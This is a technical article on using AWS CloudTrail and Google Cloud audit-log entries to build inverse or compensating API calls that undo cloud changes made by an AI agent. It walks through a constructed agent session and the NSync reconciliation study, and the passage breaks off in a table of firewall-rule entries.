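# Reversing an AI agent's cloud changes from logged API calls

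## Audit entries, inverse calls and four kinds of change

Companies rent servers, disks, networks and databases from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, and control them by sending requests over the internet. Each request is a call to the provider's application programming interface (API) and contains the name of one operation and its parameters. AWS's reference page *ReleaseAddress* describes the call that gives up a fixed IP address. The sample request on that page consists of the operation (`Action=ReleaseAddress`), the identifier of the address (`AllocationId=eipalloc-5723d13e`) and the caller's credentials. AWS carries out the operation and returns a response, here a request ID and the value "true". The request's parameters and the data in the response together make up the payload of the call.

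Engineers rarely write such requests by hand. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four more convenient routes: programming libraries, the command line, web portals, and infrastructure-as-code, where a tool such as Terraform reads a description of the desired set-up and works out which calls to make. All four use the same API, so anything a customer does results in one or more API calls. This is also true of anything done by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

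One instruction can turn into several calls. Yang and colleagues asked prototype agents to change a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from the "standard" type to the "spot" type, which Azure allows only by destroying the machine and creating another. The agent that used Terraform only had to edit one attribute, and Terraform replaced the machine. The log of such a change shows a deletion and a creation, even though the agent asked for an edit.

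Agents make mistakes in this work, and providers log the calls that change hosted resources, whoever makes them. An engineer may be able to use the log of a bad session to construct calls that reverse every change, depending on what the log contains and what kind of change each call made.

### What an audit entry records

An audit entry is the provider's record of one API call. AWS records these entries in CloudTrail, and Google records them in Cloud Audit Logs. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes a complete example. On 19 July 2023, a user named Mary_Major ran a command to start logging on a trail, a CloudTrail setting that delivers entries to storage. The entry contains her identity, the time to the second, her network address, the operation `StartLogging` and one request parameter, the trail's name. The response field is empty.

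An auditor needs little more than the log entry. An engineer who wants to reverse the call also needs to know whether the trail was already logging, which no field shows. The engineer should stop the logging only if it was off before the call.

The gap follows from the logs' purpose. AWS presents CloudTrail as an aid to operational and risk auditing, governance and compliance. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says the logs are meant to answer "who did what, where, and when?" Neither company lists restoration among the uses. AWS also warns that events appear in CloudTrail's log files in no specific order. This matters little to an auditor looking for one user's actions, but an engineer retracing a chain of changes must first work out their order.

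Both providers separate calls that configure resources from calls that read or change the data inside them. AWS calls the first group management events (such as creating a subnet or attaching a policy to a role) and the second data events (such as writing an item to a database table). Google's Admin Activity logs cover changes to configuration or metadata. Its Data Access logs cover calls that create, modify or read the customer's data and, unlike AWS's data events, also include calls that only read configuration.

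CloudTrail trails store management events by default, but they store data events only if the customer turns them on. Google Cloud customers cannot turn off Admin Activity entries, but Data Access logging is off by default for every service except the BigQuery data warehouse. So an agent may be able to empty a table row by row without leaving an entry, even though changing the table's settings would leave one.

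This division sorts calls by what they operate on, which is a poor guide to what they destroy. For example, deleting a whole disk destroys every file on the disk, but it is a configuration call, which CloudTrail logs by default.

### Inverse calls and compensating calls

An inverse call is an API call that returns the affected resource to its before-state, meaning the configuration and data it had just before the logged call. This definition covers the resource's state, not its history. In their 2011 survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace reserve the word "rollback" for a perfect reversal that leaves no evidence of the action or its undoing. Cloud customers cannot achieve this because CloudTrail's immutable 90-day event history keeps both the mistake and its correction.

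A compensating call is weaker because it offsets an effect but leaves a difference that the customer accepts, such as a new identifier or a cost. Colombo and Pace give the example of a bank transfer. The bank sends the money back and may charge a fee. Even without a fee, the account differs from one that never took part, because it has had two transfers.

The idea comes from database research. Colombo and Pace trace it to work by Davies in 1973 and Gray in 1981, but its best-known form is the saga. Long transactions hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that completed.

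A saga works because its designers prepared for failure. In Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, current guidance for cloud developers, the system records information about each step and how to undo it while the original operation runs. Compensation depends on the application having enough information to undo each step, and Microsoft advises designers to place irreversible steps after all the critical checks have passed. In its guidance on sagas, Microsoft calls the point after which compensation no longer applies the "pivot" transaction. An agent that decides on its calls as it goes has no such plan, so it may delete a disk in its second call and discover only in its ninth that the task made no sense.

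According to Colombo and Pace, there are two ways to return to an earlier state without that preparation. One is to restore saved copies of the data, which takes a lot of storage. The other is to keep a record of actions and reverse them, which requires knowing how to reverse each one.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the second approach built for agents. The software intercepts each tool call and stores its inputs and outputs in a log of its own. If the agent fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool helps, the software works back through the log and runs a paired tool for each completed action. For example, `bookFlight` is paired with `cancelFlight`, which takes the confirmation reference from the booking's response as its argument.

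The design only partly carries over to cloud calls. The inputs and outputs of a call that changes a setting may contain the new value but not the old one. Where RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In a cloud account, this would cause the most serious errors with some operations that have no compensating call because their effects are permanent.

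### Four kinds of change

What a reversal needs depends on what the original call did.

Reversing a creation requires the least information, since a second call can delete the new resource using only its identifier. That identifier is usually server-assigned, meaning the provider chooses it, so it appears in the response to the call and not in the request.

To reverse a modification, the engineer needs the old value, but the request holds only the new one. Some calls can either create or modify. For example, a call that stores a policy under a given name may add a policy or replace an existing one, and the request doesn't show which. To reverse such a call, the engineer must delete the policy if the name was previously unused, or restore the earlier text if it was taken.

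Deletions take the most information to reverse, and their log entries supply the least. Rebuilding a deleted resource requires its full configuration and all its data, but a deletion request only has to identify the resource. AWS's *terminate-instances*, the reference page for the command that permanently removes servers, gives only one required argument, a list of up to 1,000 server IDs. The response includes each server's state before and after the call ("running", then "shutting-down") but not its size, network or disks. A creation request has to describe the resource at least in outline, so the log entry for a server's creation may be more useful for rebuilding it than the entry for its deletion, provided that the log reaches back far enough and nobody changed the server in the meantime. The exception is a soft delete, in which the provider marks the resource as deleted but keeps it for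 a limited time. Reversing a soft delete within that time requires only the resource's identifier.

The remaining kind of change is an action with effects outside the account, such as sending a message, and it may have no inverse. Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of a letter already in the post, which a company can compensate for by phoning the customer and asking them to ignore it. The other kinds of change can also have outside effects. If an agent opens a network port for ten minutes, closing it restores the configuration exactly but does not remove an intruder who got in while it was open.

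### What an inverse call needs, stated formally

Let *s* be the state of the affected resource before the call, *s′* its state after the call, and *e* the audit entry. An inverse call needs whatever part of *s* cannot be computed from *s′* and *e*.

Applying it requires the set *B*(*s′*, *e*) of all before-states that would have led to the same *s′* and *e*. If *B* has one member, that member is *s*, so the entry and the current state are enough to identify it. If *B* has several, identifying *s* also requires information from another source, such as a backup, an older entry or a configuration file. Choosing among *n* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *n* bits.

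The size of *B* varies enormously. Suppose a call changes a server's machine type, the provider offers 512 types, and the entry holds only the new one. The missing information is the old type, about nine bits, which a colleague might remember. If a call instead deletes a 100-gibibyte disk and the entry holds only the disk's identifier, up to about 859 billion bits can be missing, and only a copy of the disk can supply them.

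Sometimes the API's behaviour shrinks *B* without information from the log. According to AWS's *AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress*, the reference page for the call that adds inbound rules to a firewall, AWS returns an error if the rule already exists, so a successful call proves that the rule was absent before. A successful call to `StartLogging`, the call in the specimen entry above, doesn't show the earlier state.

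Reversing a change requires knowing *s* and having some call that leads from *s′* back to it. An engineer with a complete description of a deleted server may still be unable to restore it under its old identifier, because the provider assigns identifiers. The best available result is then a compensating call. An operation is irreversible, however good the records are, if no later call available to the customer can reverse its effect.

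The rule also assumes the resource is still in state *s′*. If a colleague has changed it since, an inverse call computed from *s′* may overwrite that change.

### A constructed session

The following session is invented, but every call in it is a real AWS operation. An agent with broad permissions has instructions to tidy up an account and cut its costs. It makes seven calls under six labels.

| Label | Call | Effect | Kind of change |
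|---|---|---|---|
| A | `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` | Opens port 22, used for remote logins, in a firewall | Creation of a rule |
| B | `RunInstances` | Starts a new server | Creation |
| C | `ModifyInstanceAttribute` | Moves another server to a smaller machine type | Modification |
| D | `DeleteRolePolicy` | Removes an inline policy, a set of permissions stored inside a role | Deletion |
| E | `TerminateInstances`, then `ReleaseAddress` | Removes a web server, then gives up its fixed IP address | Two deletions |
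| F | `DeleteVolume` | Removes a disk that has no snapshot | Deletion |

Call A is better labeled a creation, because AWS treats each firewall rule as a separate object and returns the new rules in the response. It could also be labeled a modification, since the firewall (which AWS calls a "security group") already existed and only gained a rule.

The two halves of E differ in how far they can be undone. AWS describes termination as "permanent and irreversible", and by default it also deletes the disks that were attached when the server launched, so one call can remove several resources. The address returns to a pool that AWS uses to supply other customers, and AWS says only that the former holder "might be able to recover it". Both statements concern the original server and address. Whether a replacement would do depends partly on what else, inside or outside the account, still points to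 the originals.

AWS's *DeleteVolume* specifies that a customer can delete a volume, AWS's term for a virtual disk, only when no server is using it, so the one deleted in F was already detached. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026) warns that the data is gone after deletion and suggests taking a snapshot, a stored copy, beforehand, but nobody took one. In late 2025, AWS introduced a soft delete for volumes, described in *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025). Customers can set a retention rule, and a deleted volume that matches it stays recoverable for the chosen period with its tags, permissions and encryption status intact, but the volume in F matched no such rule.

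## What a CloudTrail entry supplies for an inverse call

CloudTrail stores each audit entry in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines about thirty fields, many of which describe the caller and the connection. An engineer building an inverse call mainly uses six of these fields.

| Field | Content | Use in a reversal |
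|---|---|---|
| `eventName` | The operation | Determines which operation could reverse it |
| `requestParameters` | The parameters the caller sent | Usually gives the target and the new values |
| `responseElements` | The data AWS returned, for calls that make changes | Gives server-assigned identifiers and, occasionally, old values |
| `resources` | Identifier, owner and type of each resource involved | Confirms the target |
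| `errorCode` | The error, if the call failed | Marks calls that changed nothing |
| `readOnly` | True for reads, false for writes | Marks calls that need no reversal |

An operation's name doesn't always identify the service that was called. AWS's *Understanding DynamoDB log file entries* includes a sample `CreateCluster` call to a caching service, and AWS's Kubernetes service has an operation with the same name. The `eventSource` field identifies the service, and `awsRegion` gives the region the inverse call must go to.

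The target can appear in any of three fields. `resources` is the natural place for it, but that field is optional. AWS's *CloudTrail ログファイルの例*, a Japanese-language page of sample log files, omits it from the entries for starting servers and for creating users and roles. Usually the target is in the request. But in the sample entry for `UpdateTable`, which changes a database table's settings, the logged request contains only the new capacity, and the table's name appears only in the response.

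CloudTrail has no field for a resource's state before a change. An entry includes old values only when the operation's request or response contains them.

### Filtering out reads and failed calls

Most CloudTrail entries need no reversal because they record calls that changed nothing. For *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Guan and colleagues collected CloudTrail entries while making small changes to five cloud set-ups. The log of one change averaged between 183 and 3,736 entries, depending on the set-up, and only about eight to ten of those were for calls that altered anything.

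The `readOnly` field is a reasonable first filter, but it isn't fully reliable. AWS's sample entries for `UpdateTable` and `DeleteTable` lack the field. Another sample entry records a database query that only reads (a `SELECT` statement) but has `readOnly` set to false, apparently because the operation that carried the query can also write. Mistaking a read for a write wastes a few minutes of the engineer's time, whereas missing a write leaves the agent's change in place. So if the field is absent, it's safer to assume a write unless the operation's name starts with a word like "Describe" or "List".

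An agent that is about to replace a policy may well call `GetRolePolicy` first and receive the full existing text, which an inverse call could use to restore the policy. CloudTrail logs the read but not the text, because AWS leaves the response field null for read-only operations. A log of tool outputs kept by the agent's own software, like the one Perera and colleagues built, would contain the text.

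Failed calls need more care because their entries look like writes. In one of AWS's samples, a user tries to update the trail `myTrail2`. The entry contains the full requested change, `readOnly` set to false, and the error code `TrailNotFoundException`. Reversing that call by mistake would do no harm because the trail doesn't exist.

The same mistake could do damage with firewall rules, because an engineer who missed the duplicate-rule error and tried to reverse the failed call would delete a rule that existed before the agent's session.

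Checking `errorCode` alone won't catch every failure because, according to AWS, some services put error information in `responseElements` instead. Filtering out entries with errors should also remove dry runs, in which a caller tests its permissions without changing anything. Even a permitted dry run returns a `DryRunOperation` error, according to *revoke-security-group-ingress*, AWS's reference page for the command that removes inbound firewall rules.

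One call can also produce two entries. If an entry has a missing or wrong field, CloudTrail may later deliver a correction with an `addendum` field that contains the updated values and the original entry's ID. When one account uses a resource that belongs to another, each account receives an entry with the same `sharedEventID`. An engineer who pools logs from several accounts should match entries on these IDs, or the program will try to reverse the same call twice.

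### Call A: the request supplies the arguments

Call A opened port 22 in a firewall. A shortened entry for it, constructed but with the field names CloudTrail uses, looks like this:

```
eventName: AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress
requestParameters:
  groupId: sg-0aaa
  ipPermissions: { items: [ {
    ipProtocol: tcp, fromPort: 22, toPort: 22,
    ipRanges: { items: [ { cidrIp: 0.0.0.0/0 } ] } } ] }
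responseElements:
  _return: true
  securityGroupRuleSet: { items: [ { securityGroupRuleId: sgr-0aaa } ] }
```

The address range `0.0.0.0/0` means every IPv4 address on the internet. The inverse operation is `RevokeSecurityGroupIngress`, which takes the same group and the same rule:

```
RevokeSecurityGroupIngress
  GroupId: sg-0aaa
  IpPermissions: [ {
    IpProtocol: tcp, FromPort: 22, ToPort: 22,
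    IpRanges: [ { CidrIp: 0.0.0.0/0 } ] } ]
```

The engineer can reuse all the values in the logged request but can't paste the request itself into the new call. AWS's programming library requires parameter names that begin with capitals, and plain lists where CloudTrail wraps each list in an extra `items` layer.

Others have already automated this kind of reversal. *Event-Driven AWS Security* (Rich, 2016), a post on the Securosis site, presents about 100 lines of code that read a logged firewall change and reverse it, which took place within ten seconds in Rich's limited testing. AWS later published a similar tool in *How to Automatically Revert and Receive Notifications About Changes*. When someone adds an inbound rule to a monitored security group, the log event triggers a small program on Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand. The program removes the rule and emails the administrator.

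noweder, in *Using AWS Lambda to Revert Unauthorized Security Group Changes*, reproduces code for such a tool from a template with a 2017 Amazon copyright notice. The program checks that the operation is `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` and that the group is the monitored one. It then renames the logged fields, removes the `items` layers and calls `RevokeSecurityGroupIngress`. Its permissions on the firewall allow only that one operation on that one group, so a bug in it could close ports but never open them.

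The code works for a rule like the one in call A, but it would mishandle several others:

- It never checks `errorCode`. The template's security group starts with a rule that admits web traffic on port 443. If someone tried to add that rule again, AWS would reject the call as a duplicate, and if the failed event reached the program, it would remove the original rule and cut off the website.
- If one logged permission contains both IPv4 and IPv6 ranges, the program removes only the IPv6 ones and leaves the port open to the rest.
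- A rule can admit traffic from another security group instead of an address range. The program looks for an address list, finds none and stops with an error, so the rule stays.

The same operation can also produce entries with different structures. *Potential administrative port open to the world via AWS security group*, a detection rule from the monitoring company Datadog, looks for the address range both inside the nested `ipPermissions` structure and in a `cidrIp` field directly under the request parameters. The template's code reads only the nested form. Rich had warned that his code might fail if the change was made in a way that altered the log format enough.

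Newer entries are easier to reverse because AWS now returns an identifier with each new firewall rule. Elastic's *AWS EC2 Security Group Configuration Change*, a guide for investigators, points to the `securityGroupRuleSet` in the logged response, which holds the new rules. `RevokeSecurityGroupIngress` accepts rule identifiers in place of the full description, so the engineer copies only one value and doesn't have to convert field names. This doesn't work for older entries, such as a 2019 example from AWS in which the response contains only a request ID and the value "true".

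An engineer who has to describe the rule must match its protocol, ports and source exactly. The rule's free-text description is optional and best left out, because AWS requires an exact match if it is included. If the values don't match in a network that the customer created, AWS returns an error and removes nothing, but in the account's default network it returns no error and lists the unmatched rules in the response. A program that checks only for errors would then report port 22 as closed while it was still open. AWS recommends reading the group afterwards to confirm the removal.

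### Call B: the response supplies the identifier

Call B started a server. Its request describes the server the agent wanted, and the response identifies the one it got:

```
eventName: RunInstances
requestParameters: { instanceType: t3.large, minCount: 1, maxCount: 1, ... }
responseElements: { instancesSet: { items: [ { instanceId: i-0bbb, ... } ] } }
```

The inverse is `TerminateInstances` with the identifier `i-0bbb` from the response. The response is also the reliable source for the number of servers, because the caller can request a range and AWS starts as many as it can within that range.

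An engineer can reverse some creations from the request alone, because the caller chooses the name. In one of AWS's samples, a user named Mary creates a user named Richard, and the name in the request is enough to delete him. The response adds a user ID that AWS assigned. If someone has since deleted Richard and created another user with that name, the new user will have a different ID, so the engineer can see that the logged creation no longer needs reversing.

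### Calls C and D: the old value is missing

Call C moved a server to a smaller machine type, and call D deleted a policy stored inside a role. Their entries are short:

```
eventName: ModifyInstanceAttribute
requestParameters: { instanceId: i-0ccc, instanceType: { value: t3.small } }
responseElements: { _return: true }

eventName: DeleteRolePolicy
requestParameters: { roleName: report-builder, policyName: read-invoices }
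responseElements: null
```

The engineer knows which calls would reverse C and D but lacks one argument for each. Reversing C requires calling `ModifyInstanceAttribute` again with the old machine type, but C's entry contains only the new type. Reversing D requires `PutRolePolicy`, which stores a policy in a role, but D's entry contains the policy's name without its text.

Some operations do return the old value. Calls that start, stop or terminate servers return each server's current and previous state. In AWS's sample `StopInstances` entry, both servers went from "running" to "stopping", so starting them again would reverse the call. If the previous state had been "stopped", there would be nothing to reverse. The engineer should match servers by identifier, not position, because the sample `StartInstances` entry lists its two servers in opposite orders in the request and the response.

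In the `UpdateTable` sample, the caller asks for 25 units of read capacity and 25 of write capacity, and the response describes a table with 10 of each and the status "UPDATING". AWS evidently answered before it had finished the change, so the entry contains both the old and new values. The log of an `UpdateTable` call can therefore supply everything its inverse needs, while the log of call C cannot, even though both calls resize something. An engineer has to check each operation for the old values, because responses to other calls describe the resource after the change.

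When AWS removes firewall rules, it returns the protocol, ports, source and description of each one, which is more than most deletion calls return. If an agent deleted a rule by its identifier alone, the request would not contain enough information to restore it, but a logged copy of the response would.

### Finding the old value in earlier entries

An old value that is missing from one entry may be in an earlier one, because someone or something had to set it. The latest successful call that wrote the same field of the same resource before the agent's call contains the old value, provided the log includes every such write.

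For call C, suppose the log also contains these entries for server `i-0ccc`:

| Date | Call | Machine type in the entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | `RunInstances` | m5.large | Success |
| 12 June | `ModifyInstanceAttribute` | m5.xlarge | Success |
| 20 June | `ModifyInstanceAttribute` | m5.2xlarge | Error: not authorised |
| 2 July | `ModifyInstanceAttribute` (the agent's call C) | t3.small | Success |

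The server was an m5.xlarge before the agent's call. An engineer who forgot to filter out failed calls would restore it as an m5.2xlarge, which is larger and more expensive.

The search has to cover every operation that can write the field. If the June entries did not exist, the engineer would find the machine type in the March creation entry, which records the type in the request and the server's identifier in the response. For call D, the engineer looks for the latest successful `PutRolePolicy` with the same role and policy names. That call's request contains the policy's text, which the engineer copies unchanged into the new call.

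Sometimes an engineer has to combine several entries to reverse one call. AWS's samples include an `UpdateTable` call on a database table named Music and, about eleven hours later, the deletion of a table with the same name. The deletion's response gives the table's final capacity and an item count of zero, but not its key structure, the fields that identify each item. The earlier `UpdateTable` response gives the key structure. With both entries, an engineer can create an empty table with the same name, keys and capacity. If the table had contained data, neither entry would help restore that data.

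The search can fail if the value was a default that no caller ever set. Creation responses often include defaults that the request left out. In the `CreateCluster` sample, the response gives the cluster's weekly maintenance window, Thursday from 13:00 to 14:00, which the request did not set. If the response omits the setting too, the engineer needs to know AWS's default on the day of creation, which may differ from the current one.

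The last write may also be older than CloudTrail's 90-day event history, and a trail contains nothing from before the customer set it up. Many servers and policies are older than 90 days, so an account without a long-running trail will often have no entry for that write.

In both of these cases the search returns nothing, so the engineer at least knows that the value is missing. Changes made by AWS services are more dangerous because the search may return a wrong value that looks right. Suppose a customer sets a table's capacity to 10, and an automatic scaling service later raises it to 40. If the service makes an ordinary API call, the log entry lists the service as the caller, and a search restricted to the company's own users would miss it. CloudTrail also has a separate entry type for events that a service generates itself, with the details in `serviceEventDetails` instead of the request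 parameters. A search that misses the change would return 10, with no sign of an error.

Timing can also cause a wrong answer. `eventTime` is precise only to the second, so if a script writes the same setting twice within a second, the times do not show which value came last.

A configuration history, such as the one AWS Config keeps for customers who turn it on, can supply old values in many of these cases.

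### Overwriting calls

`PutRolePolicy` is an overwriting call, which creates a setting or replaces an existing one. The CloudTrail entry doesn't show which happened, because the call doesn't specify it and the response is empty.

For calls C and D the engineer knew the inverse operation and lacked an argument, but here even the operation is unknown. Earlier entries can supply both:

| Latest earlier successful entry for this role and policy name | Before-state | Inverse call |
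|---|---|---|
| `PutRolePolicy` | The text in that entry | `PutRolePolicy` with that text |
| `DeleteRolePolicy` | No such policy | `DeleteRolePolicy` |
| `CreateRole`, with no later call on this policy | No such policy | `DeleteRolePolicy` |
| None, and the log starts after the role's creation | Unknown | None until another source settles it |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because in both, the log has no earlier entry for the policy. If the log goes back to the role's creation, the missing entry proves that the policy didn't exist, because a new role starts with no stored policies. If the log starts later, someone may have written the policy before the log began.

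If the engineer guesses wrong and deletes a policy that should have gone back to its older text, programs that use the role lose their permissions. If the engineer instead restores a text that a colleague had deliberately deleted before the session, the role regains permissions the colleague meant to remove.

`PutBucketPolicy` has the same ambiguity for a storage bucket, a container for files. A bucket has only one policy, so to add a single statement, an agent has to send the whole policy again. The log entry then contains the complete new policy but doesn't mark which part is new. If the bucket already had a policy, deleting the new one would be the wrong inverse and could weaken security. For example, some policies refuse requests that arrive over an unencrypted connection, and without the policy the bucket would accept them again.

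Overwriting is common in routine administration. Yang and colleagues used 90 of AWS's own automation scripts as test scenarios, and the descriptions of six use phrases such as "creates or modifies" or "creates or updates". These six scripts cover public access settings, storage tiers, event notifications and session logging.

### NSync: reading changes from API logs at scale

The most thorough test of how much a program can learn from these logs comes from the same paper by Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and AWS. Their system, NSync, is for companies that describe their cloud set-up in Terraform code. When someone changes a resource by another route, the code no longer matches the cloud, and the next Terraform run may undo the change. NSync reads the CloudTrail log, works out what changed and edits the code to match, but does not reverse the change.

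NSync first filters the calls as described above, discarding reads, keeping only the final success from a series of retries, and dropping details such as request IDs. A language model then labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and notes the resource's type and identifier. It labels `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` as an update to the security group, although the operation's name suggests something else. NSync then groups the calls by resource and reduces each group to its net effect. For example, a creation followed by three updates becomes a creation, and an attachment followed by a detachment cancels out. Finally, an agent writes the change into the Terraform code.

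Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 scenarios in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. In 127 scenarios they made a change and then rolled it back, so the log contained many writes but the final state was unchanged. They compared NSync with an agent that used the same model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and the same logs but had only general tools for editing files and running commands.

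| | NSync | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct result in three attempts | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Correct on a single attempt | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The single-attempt figures are the better guide for reversal, because an inverse call acts on a live account and a wrong one may delete something. NSync's attempts only edit code, so a wrong one does no damage and the system can try again.

NSync also relied heavily on information from outside the log. One of its tools, `drift_report`, compares the edited code with the current state of the cloud and lists the remaining differences. When Yang and colleagues removed that tool in tests on one project, accuracy over three attempts fell from 0.98 to 0.60, close to the general agent's 0.57. When they removed the step that labels and condenses the log, accuracy stayed at 0.98 but the system used more computation. These results suggest that much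 of the detail came from the current state of the cloud, though they don't show that the log is dispensable, because the agent still had the raw log in the second test.

A reversal needs the state before the change, which is no longer in the live account, whereas NSync needs the state after it, which it can look up there. NSync's method of condensing the log also discards some of what a reversal would need. If a log contains several updates to a resource and then its deletion, NSync keeps only the deletion, but an engineer trying to rebuild the resource would want the updates.

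For resources that Terraform manages, the outdated code may record their state before a change. The general agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the existing code to the cloud, which would have undone the change. Yang and colleagues counted this as an error because the task was to preserve the change. It could be the right approach for an engineer reversing an agent's session, as long as the code covers the affected resources and was up to date when the session began.

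Most of NSync's remaining failures came from the step that brings an existing resource under Terraform's control. In one case the agent had both parts of a resource's identifier but put them in the wrong order. A program that builds inverse calls could likewise have every value it needs and still fail because one is in the wrong format.

Yang and colleagues also excluded scripts with irreversible effects from the test scenarios, such as enlarging a disk, which AWS does not allow customers to shrink. They kept a scenario only after confirming that they could return the set-up to its original configuration, which they had on file. The 0.97 therefore measures how well NSync describes changes known to be reversible, and it can't be used to estimate what share of an agent's changes an engineer could reverse from the log.

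## What a Google Cloud audit entry supplies for an inverse call

Google's log format has a field that CloudTrail lacks, `resourceOriginalState`, which is meant to hold a resource's state before a change. There is little sign that Google's services fill it reliably. If they did, an engineer could reverse most configuration changes from a single entry. Instead, the engineer usually has to rely on other parts of the entry. For changes to access permissions, those parts are more useful than what CloudTrail offers.

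### The AuditLog structure

A Google Cloud audit entry has two layers. The outer layer, `LogEntry`, is the format for all Google Cloud log messages and holds the time, the log's name and a unique `insertId`. Its `protoPayload` field contains an `AuditLog` object, which describes the API call. Google Cloud's *AuditLog*, the reference page for that object, defines 17 fields, eight of which matter most for a reversal.

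| Field | Content | Use in a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| `methodName` | The operation | Determines which operation could reverse it |
| `resourceName` | The target, or the collection it belongs to | Gives the target |
| `request` | The parameters the caller sent | Gives the new values |
| `response` | The data Google returned | Gives server-assigned values and sometimes the resulting state |
| `resourceOriginalState` | The state before the change | Would give the old values |
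| `metadata` | Details specific to the service | Sometimes lists what changed |
| `serviceData` | A deprecated predecessor of `metadata` | Lists changes to access policies |
| `status` | An error code and message, if the call failed | Marks calls that changed nothing |

Google may leave large or privacy-sensitive values out of `request` and `response`, and some services add details to them only if the customer turns on an extra setting.

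`resourceName` is a path such as `projects/PROJECT_ID/datasets/DATASET_ID`. When a call creates a resource, the path may stop at the collection, as in one of Google's examples, which ends in `/instances`. The engineer then has to take the new resource's name from the request or response.

Filtering works much as it does in CloudTrail. Successful calls in Google's samples have an empty `status`. Some requests also have a `validateOnly` option, which makes the service check the request without carrying it out. An engineer should discard entries with that option set, too.

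The format also includes a `callerAgent` field, which Google sets when the caller is an agent. This could help separate agents' calls from human users' calls, but the field has no subfields, so it can't show which agent or session made a call. Developers can add that information themselves for Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, a request can include up to four custom entries for the log, each with a value of up to 1,200 characters. An agent could use one to record its session number. It could also read a short setting before changing it and record the old value in the log entry.

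### The field for the original state

Google Cloud defines `resourceOriginalState` as the resource's "original state before mutation". The field is present only for operations that successfully modified the targeted resource or resources. It should generally contain all changed fields, except those already in the entry's `request`, `response`, `metadata` or `serviceData`.

This is close to what an inverse call needs, because the live resource still holds the fields that didn't change. A deletion removes every field, so its entry should contain the resource's whole configuration.

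The exception is ambiguous, though. Suppose an agent changes a firewall rule's priority from 900 to 1000, and the request includes only the new value. If the exception covers any field that appears in the request, `resourceOriginalState` can omit the priority, and the entry doesn't contain the old value. If the exception covers only old values that appear elsewhere, `resourceOriginalState` should contain 900. The second reading fits the field's purpose better, but the wording allows both. "Should" and "in general" also let each service omit the field.

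Google's reference doesn't list the services that fill `resourceOriginalState`. The sample in Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* records a successful permission change without the field, but Google shortened that sample, so the full entry may have included it. The security company Sekoia.io publishes raw entries in *Google Cloud Audit Logs*. Three of them, from June 2022, record two successful updates and the successful deletion of a cluster on Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of servers. None contains the field. The two updates don't contain the new settings either, only the name of the object and the operation. Another entry records a user changing a recovery email address but contains neither the old address nor the new one.

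These are only a few entries, mostly about logins and several years old, so some services may well fill the field. Google Cloud's *Change log for GCP_CLOUDAUDIT* lists changes to the software that converts audit entries for Google's security-monitoring product. Between April 2023 and April 2026, it mentions well over a hundred logged fields but never `resourceOriginalState`. This may be another sign that services rarely fill the field, but the evidence is weak because the list covers only changes and the software may have handled the field from the start.

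The same list includes other fields that record differences. `instanceMetadataDelta.addedMetadataKeys` names the settings that a call added to a virtual machine, which is enough to remove them. The list also includes the request fields `Original Data` and `New Data`, so at least one service appears to log both old and new values, though the list doesn't identify it. Google's services seem to record before-state information in service-specific fields more often than in the field designed for it.

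An engineer can search a project's log for `protoPayload.resourceOriginalState:*` to find every entry that has the field. It's better to do this before an incident, by making harmless changes in a test project and looking at the entries they produce.

Google has a firmer rule for one part of the before-state, the resource's location. When a call moves a resource, the entry must give the old location in `originalLocations` and the new one in `currentLocations`. If an agent moves a storage bucket to another region, the entry should include the original region, so an inverse call can move it back.

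### Updating or deleting a firewall rule

In Compute Engine, Google's service for virtual machines and their networks, each firewall rule is a separate resource with a name the customer chooses. Datadog's detection rule *Google Compute Engine firewall rule modified* detects the logged methods `v1.compute.firewalls.insert`, `patch` and `delete`.

The Google equivalent of call A, which opened port 22, would be an `insert`. Reversing it takes a `delete` with the rule's name, which is in the request because the caller chose it.

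Now suppose that a rule named `allow-ssh` admits remote logins only from the company's internal network, and an agent opens it to the whole internet. A shortened entry, constructed from the method's parameters, would look like this:

```
methodName: v1.compute.firewalls.patch
resourceName: projects/example-project/global/firewalls/allow-ssh
request: { sourceRanges: [ 0.0.0.0/0 ] }
```

The old address range does not appear in the request. It would appear in the entry only if Compute Engine filled in `resourceOriginalState`, and Google doesn't document whether it does.

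The request narrows down what is missing. According to Google Cloud's *Method: firewalls.patch*, the call follows JSON merge patch, a standard format for partial updates. Fields in the request replace existing ones, a field set to null is deleted, and omitted fields stay as they were. So the inverse is another patch to the same fields, and the engineer doesn't need the rest of the rule. However, a merge patch replaces whole lists. If an agent adds one address range to a rule that has five, the request contains all six without marking the new one.

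A deletion entry contains less:

```
methodName: v1.compute.firewalls.delete
resourceName: projects/example-project/global/firewalls/allow-ssh
```

*Compute Engine API . firewalls*, a reference for Google's Python library, shows that the call to delete a firewall rule takes only the project and the rule's name. Unlike AWS's response, which describes the removed rule, Compute Engine's response describes only the deletion operation.

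As with CloudTrail, earlier entries can supply the old rule:

| Date | Method | Fields in the request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | `insert` | Source 10.0.0.0/8, priority 1000, TCP port 22 allowed |
| 9 May | `patch` | Priority 900 |
| 2 July | The agent's call | Depends on the call |

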